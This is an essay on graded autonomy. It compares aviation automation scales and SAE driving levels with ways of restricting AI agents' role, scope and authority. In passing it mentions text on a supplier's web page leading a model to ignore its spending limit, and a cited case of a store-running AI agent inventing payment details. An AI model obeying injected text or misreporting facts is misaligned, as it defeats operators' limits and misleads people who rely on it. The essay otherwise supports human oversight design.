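# Graded autonomy and restricted operating modes: what aviation and driving levels offer for AI systems

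## What can be graded: role, scope and authority

Graded autonomy means giving a machine part of the control over a task, under stated conditions. Aviation has worked this way for more than a century. The Sperry company's 1912 autopilot held an aircraft straight and level on a compass course while the pilot did everything else. A modern airliner's autopilot can fly the climb, cruise, descent and landing, but the pilots generally still handle taxiing and take-off. Engineers usually describe partial automation in road vehicles using the driving levels of SAE International, a standards body. Companies and regulators are now working out similar arrangements for AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions.

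The automation chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2003 human factors design standard defines automation as a device or system independently carrying out a function that a human used to perform. Autonomy is a matter of degree. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Decision support informs or advises a human who makes the decision. It may narrow the options to a few or suggest one, on request or unprompted. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions through software tools, such as updating a customer database or making a payment. There is no consensus on what counts as an agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority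 (IMDA), but most agents do some independent planning, deciding and acting over several steps.

The distinction between decision support and agents matters most when something goes wrong. Bad advice can lead a human to a bad decision, but the human still has a chance to catch the error. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a system acts for itself, the failure is an unwanted action.

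### Why designers and regulators want a middle ground

Graded autonomy can preserve what a machine does well while limiting its errors, which neither a ban nor full autonomy can do. Most jobs also include steps where errors do very different amounts of harm. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, lists task features that should affect how far to delegate, including how critical the task is, how easily someone can check the result and whether anyone can undo it. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on executing a trade than on drafting an email, because a user can delete the draft but nobody can recall the trade. The FAA had put a similar rule into its design standard two decades earlier. Under that rule, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option when a task carries more uncertainty and risk, but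 tasks with little of either can be highly automated.

Human attention is also scarce. IMDA warns that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, and recommends requiring approval only at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. This middle setting reserves reviewers' time for actions where an error could do serious harm.

Some evidence suggests that users want this too. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each respondent rated nine scenarios from a pool of 45, one from each of nine areas of life. In their free-text answers, people often wanted the AI to carry out much of the task and a human to keep oversight or the final say. Reactions to written scenarios are weak evidence of what people would accept from a working product. The paper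 also describes a deployment in which an AI agent ran a small store for a month, invented payment details, priced items below cost and gave in easily to requests for discounts. A fixed price floor would have prevented the below-cost sales and left the agent running the rest of the store.

However, partial automation is not automatically safer than full automation or full human control. The FAA advises designers to automate either all of a practised routine or none of it, because automating part of it does not improve performance and may worsen it. It also warns that people cannot stay aware of a system's state by watching passively. A partly automated system may therefore make errors that an inattentive human fails to catch.

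### The purchasing assistant

Suppose a company uses a software assistant to buy its supplies. The assistant's role, scope and authority can each change while the other two stay the same.

Role is how the task is divided between the machine and the human. The assistant might watch the stock, compare suppliers and recommend an order, which a human buyer then places. Or it might also place the order itself, once the buyer has approved it. The assistant's authority is the same in both arrangements, because no money moves without the buyer's consent, but the buyer's job is different. A buyer who enters the order on the supplier's site will read the quantities at least once, while one who taps "approve" may not.

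Scope covers the kinds of action the machine may take and the conditions under which it may take them. The obvious limit is on spending, say $500 or $50,000 an order, but the company could also limit the assistant to certain suppliers, goods or dates. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for digital identities for agents, gives a similar example in which a user lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission expires automatically. For software in general, IMDA also includes which systems an agent can reach and whether it can write to them or only read from them. In a car, the comparable limits are the roads, speeds and weather in which the system may drive.

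Authority is what the machine may do without a human's consent, and whose decision prevails in a conflict. A company can vary the assistant's authority while keeping its role, placing orders, and its $50,000 limit fixed. The company can require approval before each order, let each order go through after 24 hours unless the buyer vetoes it, or let orders go through at once. The buyer can stop any order under either the approval rule or the veto rule, but if the buyer is on holiday and doesn't respond, the order goes through only under the veto rule.

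The part of the definition about conflict applies when the buyer wants something that the software would block, such as an order over budget. Under FAA guidance, users should be able to override automation that vetoes their actions, unless there is too little time for them to decide. Purchasing staff nearly always have enough time, but pilots may not, and the flight control laws of some airliners keep the aircraft within set limits whatever the pilot does with the stick.

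Other writers divide the subject differently and use some of the same words in other senses. IMDA separates an agent's "action-space", the range of actions open to it, from its autonomy. It also calls the action-space "authority", though it corresponds to scope as used above. Feng and colleagues draw a similar line between agency and autonomy. They contrast an agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised with one that has many tools but stops to ask for its user's feedback. Both schemes group the division of work and the need for consent under autonomy, but an operator who has to restrict an agent needs to tell them apart. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent that its operators evaluated for calm markets and that now faces a severe disruption. He offers three ways to restrict it: smaller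 position limits, mandatory human approval, or recommendations only. The first narrows the agent's scope, the second takes away authority, and the third changes its role, so an operator who decides only to "lower the level" still has to choose among them.

### Three configurations that one level ranks badly

Levels place every arrangement on a single scale. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, describes decision authority as a continuum instead of a choice between human and machine, but this is still a single scale. The following three versions of the purchasing assistant do not fit on one. In all three, the assistant does the whole job, up to and including placing the order.

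| Name | Scope | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Petty cash | Orders up to $500 | Places every order at once, alone |
| Veto window | Orders up to $50,000 | Places every order after 24 hours unless the buyer objects |
| Split limit | Orders up to $50,000 | Places orders up to $500 at once, alone; needs approval above that |

The FAA's standard reproduces a well-known ten-step scale that ranks acting alone above acting after a veto period, and acting after a veto period above acting on approval. On that scale, the petty cash arrangement is the most automated of the three. Yet the largest single order the system can place under it without review is $500, while the veto window can let through a $50,000 order if the buyer is away.

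Split limit is even harder to place. A rating based on its small orders ties it with petty cash and leaves out everything between $500 and $50,000. A rating based on its large orders puts it below both of the others, but ranking it below petty cash is backwards, because split limit permits everything that petty cash permits and more. The case is an ordinary one, since IMDA's description of an agent that works largely by itself has the agent seek approval for a payment above a predefined amount.

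Shajari's paper supplies the mathematics for this. Call one grant of permission A and another B. A is contained in B, written A ⪯ B, when A is no more permissive than B on any dimension. It follows that every request A allows, B allows too:

{q : q satisfies A} ⊆ {q : q satisfies B}

where q is any well-formed request to act. Petty cash is contained in split limit. Petty cash and the veto window, by contrast, fail the test in both directions: only petty cash allows a $400 order to go out this minute, and only the veto window allows a $40,000 order at all. The same two orders separate split limit from the veto window, provided that nobody has approved the $40,000 one. Grants like these are incomparable, and moving from one to the other is neither a promotion nor a demotion. Mathematicians call such an arrangement a partial order. A numbered scale is a total order, in which any two things either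 tie or rank one above the other, so whoever assigns the numbers has to decide how much a day's delay is worth in dollars, usually without noticing.

Ranking by the largest unreviewed order does not fix the scale either. At 200 orders a week, the petty-cash assistant can spend $100,000 before anyone reviews them, and only a further limit on scope, a weekly spending cap, would prevent that.

Organisations also have difficulty describing themselves with a single level. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), respondents said that AI's authority varied across the stages of software development within one organisation. One respondent's organisation fits no single level because it ran autonomous agents to reverse-engineer and modernise old software, while humans kept firm control of high-stakes decisions about architecture.

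There is still a decent case for levels because people use them. Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil chose five levels because the company's reviews involve lawyers and risk staff as well as engineers, and because reviewers apply a complicated scheme inconsistently or ignore it. A level can work well as shorthand for an arrangement that someone has already spelled out, but it causes problems when it is the only thing recorded on the form.

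### Capability, permission and safeguard

A capability is what a system can do, a permission is what it is allowed to do, and a safeguard is what stops it from doing more than it is allowed to. A system keeps its capabilities wherever it is installed, but its permissions depend on the setting. *ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots, notes that being able to administer medication does not authorise a machine to do so in a clinic, and that a robot fit to operate by itself in a warehouse is not therefore authorised to do so in a care home.

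People often confuse an agent's capability with its permission to act, partly because of how they measure autonomy. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A high score on such a benchmark shows what the agent could do if allowed, but doesn't show whether anyone has allowed it.

Zheng and colleagues use separate scales for capability and autonomy. Reviewers first rate an agent's capability from C1 to C5, and that rating caps the autonomy they may allow, from A1 to A5. They then choose a level at or below the cap based on whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, where the agent does single tasks when a human asks, the application goes back for redesign.

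ExxonMobil gives two deployed systems less autonomy than their capabilities would permit. One finds and repairs missing data on a platform that takes in drilling-sensor readings. It could pursue the whole goal unsupervised (C4, which would permit A4), but the company holds it at A3, where a human supervises it and approves consequential actions, because ungoverned repairs can corrupt downstream systems. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 unstructured oil-field reports a year. It could act under supervision (C3), but the company restricts it to advice (A2) because nobody can check its findings against an independent ground truth, and a mistake in sizing equipment cannot be undone once the equipment is in the well. Zheng and colleagues say the two deployments demonstrate that the framework is effective in managing risk. That seems too strong, since they leave evaluation of the framework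 to future work. The deployments do show that a large company can deliberately give a system less autonomy than it can handle and document the reasons.

The cap itself is debatable. Feng and colleagues argue that a not very capable agent can act autonomously on simple, well-scoped tasks, as their calculator agent does. Similarly, a short rule that reorders printer paper whenever the stock falls below ten boxes has almost no capability, but it can safely act alone because its scope is so small. Zheng and colleagues accept the general point in their text, yet their table caps a C1 system at A1. Capability probably should limit permission, but how tightly depends on scope, which a table with one row per level doesn't take into account.

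A permission has no effect without a safeguard to enforce it. If the purchasing assistant's limit is $500, the company might write that figure into the assistant's instructions or give it a payment card that the bank declines above $500. The permission is the same either way, but only the card still enforces it if the model misreads the instruction or text on a supplier's web page leads the model to ignore it. IMDA groups the controls most relevant to agents into access controls, guardrails that monitor and constrain behaviour, and human approvals. The permission modes of current AI agents, which determine what actions need approval, combine a permission and a safeguard in a single setting.

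Safeguards can also lag behind the permissions they are meant to enforce. Shajari describes a trading agent that has authority to place an order when the order enters a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence leads the system to cut the agent's trading limit. A queue that treats the order as already approved will send it anyway. Shajari proposes numbering each version of the agent's permissions and checking the number just before the order takes effect, so that an order cleared under version 41 fails once version 42 is in force. He tested this only for trading, in software with a simulated broker, and limits his claims to that setting.

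Several questions remain for aircraft, cars and AI systems. How did designers and regulators create the steps between forbidden and unrestricted operation, and what evidence or argument did they give for each? Did the steps work once ordinary pilots and drivers used them? Are comparable steps already in use for AI decision support, or have they only been proposed?

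## Scales of automation and what a level means

The ten-step scale in the FAA's design standard began as a way of describing underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles to find, recover and handle objects. Divers were then reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could build a robot that would do an unfamiliar job on the seabed alone, so engineers wanted to know how much of a remote operator's work a computer could take over. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank proposed the levels to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

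The original table ran to three pages. Most people know a condensed version, whose wording varies a little from one publication to the next.

| Level | What the computer does | What happens if the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing |
| 2 | Lists the options | Nothing |
| 3 | Narrows or ranks the options | Nothing |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Nothing |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves | Nothing |
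| 6 | Carries it out after a set time unless the human vetoes it | The computer acts when the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the human | The computer acts and reports |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the human only if asked | The computer acts, perhaps without the human knowing |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the human only if its program calls for it | The same |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, disregarding the human | The same |

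At levels 2 to 4 the computer only advises. At level 5 it can act, but only with the operator's consent. At level 6 it acts unless the operator objects, so a distracted operator in effect consents. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking or giving advance notice, and from level 8 it may not report the action afterwards either. SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety material, places the decision support tools that were starting to appear on air traffic controllers' workstations at levels 2 to 5, so none of them acts without a controller's approval.

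The ten steps measure more than one thing. Going from level 4 to level 5 enlarges the computer's role but not its authority, as when the purchasing assistant starts placing the orders its buyer approves. Going from level 5 to level 7 increases the computer's authority over the same job. Going from level 7 to level 9 changes only what the computer tells the operator. The scale does not measure scope, so an undersea arm at level 7 might be allowed to handle anything it finds or only one type of bolt.

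### Four stages, each with its own level

The ten levels mostly concern choosing an action and carrying it out, but a computer can also do a lot of work before that, by gathering and interpreting information. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. Each stage has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so one system can have four different levels.

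Take an imaginary tool that helps air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart.

| Stage | What the tool does | What the controller does | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Collects the position and flight plan of every aircraft in the area | Nothing, normally | High |
| Information analysis | Projects each path forward and flags pairs of aircraft that will pass too close | Can check a flagged pair on the radar display | High |
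| Decision selection | Shows three turns or climbs that would separate the pair | Chooses one or ignores them all | Low |
| Action implementation | Nothing | Gives the pilot the instruction by radio | Manual |

This tool sits at level 3 on the ten-step scale. That rating correctly reflects that the controller makes the decision, but not how much she depends on the tool in the first two stages. If the tool fails to flag a pair of aircraft, she sees no options for them, and her complete control over the decision doesn't help unless she notices the danger herself. A simpler tool that suggested turns only for conflicts the controller had already spotted would also sit at level 3, even though she wouldn't depend on it to spot them.

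Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. A designer picks a level for each stage and first asks how well people perform with it, then considers the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. Human performance comes first because automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. The controller in the example used to scan the whole display for conflicts, and now she checks alerts. She may do this very well but have become worse at finding conflicts that produce no alert.

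### Degree of automation and the case it cannot rank

Systems are harder to compare when each has four levels, one for each stage, instead of a single overall level. Researchers compare them by degree of automation, which combines stages and levels. Other things being equal, a system has a higher degree of automation if it has a higher level within a stage or automates a later stage.

For systems that each automate a single stage, the rule is easy to write down. Let s be the stage, numbered 1 to 4, and l the level within it. Then

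(s, l) ⪯ (s′, l′) if s ≤ s′ and l ≤ l′

where ⪯ now means "is no more automated than". A tool that fully automates analysis ranks above one that partly automates it. A tool that fully automates decision selection ranks above both.

The rule gives no answer when one system has the higher level and the other has the later stage. Suppose tool X fully automates analysis by telling the controller which aircraft are in conflict, and does nothing else. Tool Y slightly automates decision selection by listing the turns available to an aircraft, but leaves the controller to work out whether there is a conflict. X has the higher level but Y works at the later stage, so neither ranks above the other. The purchasing assistant's permissions also formed a partial order like this, so they could not be ranked in a single order.

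Multiplying the stage by the level doesn't reliably show which tool is more automated, because levels are ordinal. They give an order but not the distances between levels. If a low level is 1 and a high level is 3, X scores 2 × 3 = 6 and Y scores 3 × 1 = 3, so X ranks higher. But the high level could just as properly be 1.4, which is still above 1. X would then score 2.8 and Y would rank higher, although neither tool has changed. A fixed ranking would require a scale on which the distances between levels and between stages were meaningful. Researchers who ranked systems by stage and level for a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments doubted that anyone could build such a scale, though none of the experiments needed one.

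### The objection from designers

Some designers object to levels even where the ranking works. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by a Defense Science Board task force advising the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed many department-funded studies of autonomy levels and called them "counter-productive". The board's briefing slides are blunter: "Abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy".

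The task force's main complaints were that levels draw attention to the computer and away from how it works with its operator, and that they wrongly imply a vehicle can operate at one level for a whole mission. For example, any single level would be wrong for most of a flight in which an unmanned aircraft takes off and follows its route by itself, leaves an operator to decide where to point the camera, and flies home automatically if it loses its radio link.

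As a replacement, the task force wanted designers to specify which cognitive functions belong to the human and which to the computer, separately for each phase of the mission and each echelon of command. It also wanted the trade-offs made explicit. One of the five on its slides is between optimality and resilience, since a system tuned to give precise results in familiar situations becomes more brittle in unfamiliar ones. The task force thought that the department was underusing autonomy, including proven functions such as automated take-off and landing, and its recommendations were not meant to restrain machines.

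The complaint about whole missions is right, but it applies mainly to people who give a vehicle a single number. A designer can draw up one four-stage profile for take-off and another for surveillance. The task force's replacement for levels still allocates functions between human and computer, as a level does in less detail. The complaint about collaboration is harder to answer.

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed that complaint into an argument about interdependence. Dividing a task between a person and a machine creates new work, because each then needs things from the other. The air traffic controller needs to see why the tool flagged a pair of aircraft, and the tool needs to receive the instruction she has already given one of them to turn. One version of the tool might show its projected paths and update them when she gives an instruction, while another shows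 only two call signs and keeps recommending a turn she has already ordered. Both versions have the same level at every stage, but she could work with the first and would probably switch off the second.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a law from the roboticist Robin Murphy, who co-chaired the Defense Science Board's task force. It holds that any deployment of robots will fall short of the autonomy its designers aimed for, and will create or worsen a shortage of ways to coordinate with the people involved. If she is right, a design that specifies only the intended level of autonomy omits the means of coordination that operators will need most when the robot falls short of that level. Designers still have to decide who does what before they can list what the operator needs from the robot, so they need to specify both the allocation of tasks and the interdependence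 between operator and robot.

### Can high automation and high human control coexist?

Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, also wants to drop the single scale, but for a different reason. He thinks of computers as tools that people operate, and rejects the view, which he attributes to Johnson and colleagues, that they are teammates or partners. He objects that Sheridan and Verplank's levels, and the later SAE driving levels, make every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He puts automation and human control on separate axes, and argues that designers should usually aim for high levels of both.

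One of Shneiderman's examples is a surgical robot, whose automation gives the surgeon finer control by allowing more precise incisions in organs that are hard to reach. Airbags and pacemakers have high automation and low human control because nobody has time to intervene, and Shneiderman wants them to be designed extremely carefully and tested extensively. Playing the piano has low automation and high human control, since people do it for the sake of doing it themselves.

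He also gives an example of too much automation and one of a safeguard against too much human control. On the Boeing 737 MAX, flight control software called MCAS relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed that it could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and nobody trained the pilots to switch to manual override. The safeguard is on jet engines, where reverse thrust will not engage until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground. This prevents pilots from using it in the air, where they should never want it.

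The MCAS case supports Shneiderman's point better than the surgical robot does. Boeing could have given the pilots more control without reducing the automation, by telling them about the software and training them to override it. The ten-step scale doesn't capture that difference, because it assumes that humans know their options.

High automation and high human control can coexist across a whole system, because a machine can perform some functions while a human directs others. However, the trade-off remains for any single action. The purchasing assistant either needs the buyer's approval before it places a $40,000 order or it does not, and someone has to decide which, however good the interface is.

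### Do levels predict how people perform?

David Kaber, an engineer at North Carolina State University, reopened the argument over levels of automation in a 2018 article, which the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published alongside replies from other specialists. According to a summary in EE World, an engineering trade publication, he notes several criticisms, including that designers should not use some levels at all, that levels do not identify who is responsible for outcomes, and that they do not address the right design question. The inconsistent results of experiments on levels also troubled him.

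Even so, Kaber wanted to keep levels and refine them. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning report two reasons he gave: levels are handy, and designers should not discard the best guidance they have before someone offers a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning disagree with both. They argue that a model that predicts badly is not handy, and that keeping it slows the search for something better. They also doubt that finer levels will improve predictions, because they suspect the concept itself is faulty.

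Jamieson and Skraaning draw their evidence from who took part in the experiments. Only four of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used people who were not students, and those four show no consistent pattern. Airline pilots performed better with more automation, military personnel doing a task outside their expertise performed worse, and en route air traffic controllers showed no significant difference on any of the six measures. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe their own experiment, then unpublished, in which licensed nuclear plant operators worked in a full simulator with four levels of automated procedures. More automation did not significantly change the operators' performance or workload, and their awareness of the situation improved, although the usual theory predicts that it will decline.

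This is a good reason to distrust predictions about experts based on student experiments, but it is weaker evidence that levels make no difference to experts. There are only five studies, and a statistically non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small to detect an effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning have better evidence on whether levels help people at work. They cite a 2013 report by an FAA working group, which found that several airlines had based written policies on a rigid hierarchy of automation levels and later dropped it. Pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system independently and in different combinations, so the airlines concluded that the hierarchy did not exist and rewrote their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. Jamieson also describes a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling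 where a speaker asked whether anyone in the audience found levels useful, and nobody said yes. That response doesn't prove much, but the airlines' experience is stronger evidence because they had tried levels in service and had reason to want them to work.

Some of the people who created these scales have replied. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying the degree-of-automation model in some respects and elaborating it in others would meet some of Kaber's concerns. Sheridan concedes much more. In a passage quoted by EE World, he doubts that anyone can make a science of dividing functions between people and machines, and expects the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. He had already remarked in 2000, as Shneiderman notes, that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were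 expected". In a later book, he adds that he and Verplank never intended the scale to guide design. If so, the critics have mostly refuted a use that Sheridan and Verplank did not propose, though the 2000 model, which Sheridan co-wrote, was meant to guide designers.

### What a level can state

A level can be a quick and useful way to specify how a human and a machine divide one named function. If an air traffic authority certifies a tool at level 5 for issuing turn instructions, the controller knows that no instruction will reach a pilot until she approves it. A level becomes vaguer as the function gets broader, and she would learn almost nothing from the phrase "a level 5 control tower."

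A machine's level of automation doesn't measure its competence, as ExxonMobil's two deliberately restricted systems show. The Defense Science Board objected that levels wrongly imply "discrete levels of intelligence".

A lower level of automation does not mean a safer system. An airbag deploys without human approval because a delay would make it useless. A level 2 tool that omits the only safe turn from its list can lead a busy controller to make a bad choice. The tool's level does not determine whether the controller, her employer or the manufacturer is to blame.

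Finally, a level doesn't specify the conditions of use. An undersea arm that gives its operator ten seconds to veto each movement is at level 6 both in clear, still water and in a strong current with silt over the camera, when the operator can't see what she is supposed to veto.

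## The SAE driving levels

The scale for road vehicles covers a single task and allows for the conditions of use. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016, sorts driving features into six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). SAE first issued the standard in January 2014. It took most of the scheme from levels that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had published the year before, and added Level 5. The current edition dates from April 2021. Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to the project entry *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* from DIN, the German standards body.

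### The driving task and its fallback

The dynamic driving task is everything someone must do in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. It excludes choosing the destination and when to leave. Three of its subtasks determine most of the levels: steering, controlling speed, and monitoring, which here includes responding to objects and events. A driver who stays in her lane and keeps a steady gap behind a lorry is steering and controlling speed. If a ladder slides off the lorry, seeing it, recognising it and braking or swerving are all part of monitoring.

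Fallback is the response when a feature fails or reaches the edge of its operational design domain, the conditions in which its maker designed it to work. A human can perform the fallback by taking over the driving or stopping the car. A system performs it by bringing the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Ideally, the car stops on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on, but a stop in a traffic lane can also count, so considerable risk may remain.

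Driving and fallback are separate abilities. A feature may handle a traffic jam well but have no reliable way to reach the shoulder if its radar fails. In that case, it issues a request to intervene, an alert that the human must promptly take over.

### Five questions and six levels

The flow chart that Tellis, in *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, presents for a consortium of six carmakers assigns a level by asking up to five questions in order:

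1. Does the feature continuously control steering or speed in response to objects or events? If not, it is Level 0.
2. Does it control both? If not, it is Level 1.
3. Must the driver supervise it in normal operation? If so, it is Level 2.
4. Does it rely on the driver to take over when it is not operating normally? If so, it is Level 3.
5. Does it work only under limited conditions? If so, it is Level 4. If not, it is Level 5.

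| Level | SAE's name | Who steers and controls speed | Who monitors | Who performs the fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Human, on request | Limited |
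| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Any that a typical driver could manage |

The levels apply to features, not cars. One car might have Level 1 cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front, a Level 2 motorway feature, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. The level in use at any moment depends on which feature the driver has engaged. A proper description of a feature gives both its level and its operating domain, a combination SAE International calls a usage specification.

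### Level 2 to Level 3: who monitors

Tellis compares how Level 2 and Level 3 versions of a traffic-jam feature respond to debris from a truck. At Level 2, the car may drive straight towards the debris without having malfunctioned, because spotting it is the driver's job. At Level 3, the system has to recognise that it cannot deal with the debris and alert the driver early enough to take over, even if the driver was not watching the road. On a clear road, an onlooker might see no difference between the two versions.

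When a car's Level 3 system is engaged, SAE calls the human in it the fallback-ready user. He does not have to watch the road, but he must be receptive, which is less demanding than monitoring. A receptive person notices a fire alarm, for example, without watching it. The user must also react to a mechanical failure he can feel, such as a tyre blowout, even if the system gives no alert.

After a request to intervene, a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds. The definition assumes that a person can resume driving in that time. Tellis was less confident, concluding that the interface needed to bring such a driver back "requires invention".

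The boundary also has legal consequences, although SAE describes its levels as technical, not legal. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) holds the manufacturer liable at Level 3 and above, and the driver responsible below it. This is a simplification, because liability depends on each country's law, but it explains why a company might prefer to sell a very capable feature at Level 2.

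### Level 3 to Level 4: who performs the fallback

A feature that can park itself on a clear shoulder is still Level 3 if it needs a human where there is no shoulder. A Level 4 feature must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help whenever one is necessary. It need not be very useful. For example, a feature built only for dry roads can still be Level 4 if it pulls over when it starts to drizzle and waits there.

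Level 3 and Level 4 features might sound the same chime as the motorway ends. At Level 3, the chime is a request to intervene, and the user must respond. At Level 4, the user can take over driving to continue to the destination, but may sleep through the chime because the car will stop itself.

The user also has less authority over a Level 4 system than over a Level 3 system. A Level 3 system must disengage as soon as the user asks, because the user may have felt a fault that the system cannot detect. A Level 4 system may delay disengaging. SAE International gives the example of a convoy whose cars follow one another too closely for human drivers, where the system can keep control until it has moved the car out of the convoy.

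A driving feature that relies on a remote human can be Level 3 or Level 4, depending on what the human does. If the person has to take over the driving when the car signals for it, the feature is Level 3. If the person looks through the cameras of a stopped car and identifies the object ahead as an empty bag, the feature can be Level 4, because the car still does all the driving. This distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and the new terms for remote support were among the main changes of 2021, according to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021).

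### If nobody answers the request

Thomas Sheridan, who co-wrote the ten-step scale, and Toshiyuki Inagaki think SAE defined Level 3 badly. They examined the 2016 edition, in which a Level 3 system prompts the driver to take over, waits an appropriate time and then disengages, leaving nobody driving the car if the driver has not responded.

They compare this with a design that disengages only once the driver has taken over, and otherwise does what it can to bring the car to a safe stop. Let p be the probability that the driver responds in time, a the benefit of a successful human takeover, b the benefit of the system's own fallback, and c the cost of a car that nobody controls. The expected utilities are

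U(lets go) = pa − (1 − p)c

U(carries on) = pa + (1 − p)b

The second exceeds the first by (1 − p)(b + c). If drivers sometimes fail to respond, carrying on is better whenever the system's attempt to stop is preferable to having nobody in control.

The comparison assumes that p is the same for both designs, but a driver who knows that the car will stop itself may well respond less often. If an uncontrolled car is much worse than a clumsy stop, this effect would have to be very large to reverse the result. With the made-up values a = 1, b = 0.5, c = 10 and p = 0.95, the design that gives up control scores 0.45, while the design that stops the car scores 0.5 even if its driver never responds.

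Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that a level is missing between Levels 3 and 4, in which the driver is expected to respond but the system can handle the situation if she doesn't. SAE's 2014 edition had such a level. Inagaki and Sheridan would either restore it or rewrite Level 3 so that the system performs the fallback when the driver fails to.

SAE's 2021 edition partly addresses them. It describes a "failure mitigation strategy", which stops the car in its lane if a Level 3 user ignores the request to take over. However, SAE treats this as a vehicle function outside the levels, so a Level 3 car need not have it. The 2021 text also allows a Level 4 system to ask the driver to take over first, if it can stop safely without an answer, so Level 4 now covers most of the missing level. Anyone comparing two Level 3 cars would still need to find out what each does if the driver faints.

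### A level is the maker's declaration

J3016 imposes no requirements. A feature that sometimes needs a remote human to perform the fallback is Level 3 rather than Level 4, and SAE warns against calling it unsafe or non-compliant for that reason.

An observer also cannot determine a feature's level by watching the car. According to SAE International, no set of tests could do so conclusively, because a level expresses what the maker intended the feature and its user to do. For example, an observer who sees a car signal for help and receive it does not learn whether the car could have stopped safely by itself, there and everywhere else in its domain.

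The rule has some odd results. A Level 3 user who falls asleep is still the fallback-ready user, although he is not fulfilling that role. A Level 5 feature that cannot handle one particular road does not automatically drop to Level 4. A prototype designed to be Level 4 is Level 4 even if a test driver supervises it constantly.

Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, social researchers who have interviewed developers of self-driving vehicles, reject that treatment of prototypes. They argue that a vehicle needing a backup driver for safety is at most Level 3 in practice, and may bring all the usual problems of complacency and handover. SAE's rule has the advantage that a feature keeps the same label from its first road test to its sale. But the safety of a cyclist beside the prototype depends on whether the test driver is paying attention, so an authority that licenses road tests should consider how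 the prototype is supervised, whatever its label.

The plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions* treats a stated level and operating domain as the developer's promise to the public about what a feature can do. This is probably the best way to read a level, but someone else still has to check that the developer keeps the promise, and use of J3016 is voluntary.

Some systems fall outside the scheme. Automatic emergency braking and stability control intervene only for a moment, and a blind-spot warning only informs, so none of them changes the driver's ongoing job. A car could therefore have every warning and emergency system on the market and still be Level 0. Ordinary cruise control, which holds a set speed without reacting to the car in front, also counts as Level 0. The ten-step scale has three levels for computers that only advise, but SAE's scheme has none.

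### Hands-free across a city

A driving feature might take a car from a suburban garage to an office across town, stopping at lights, turning across oncoming traffic and going round parked vans while the driver keeps her hands in her lap. Under the manual's instructions, she must watch the road throughout and take over whenever the car makes a mistake.

The feature is Level 2 by the third question, because it controls both steering and speed and the driver must supervise it. A feature that only stays in lane and keeps its distance on a motorway is also Level 2. None of the five questions is about the driver's hands, and the ability to drive on city streets is part of the feature's operating domain rather than its level.

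Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Mercedes-Benz will offer early access to a point-to-point driver-assistance system in selected Californian cities from December 2026. If drivers must supervise the system, it is Level 2, even if they may take their hands off the wheel.

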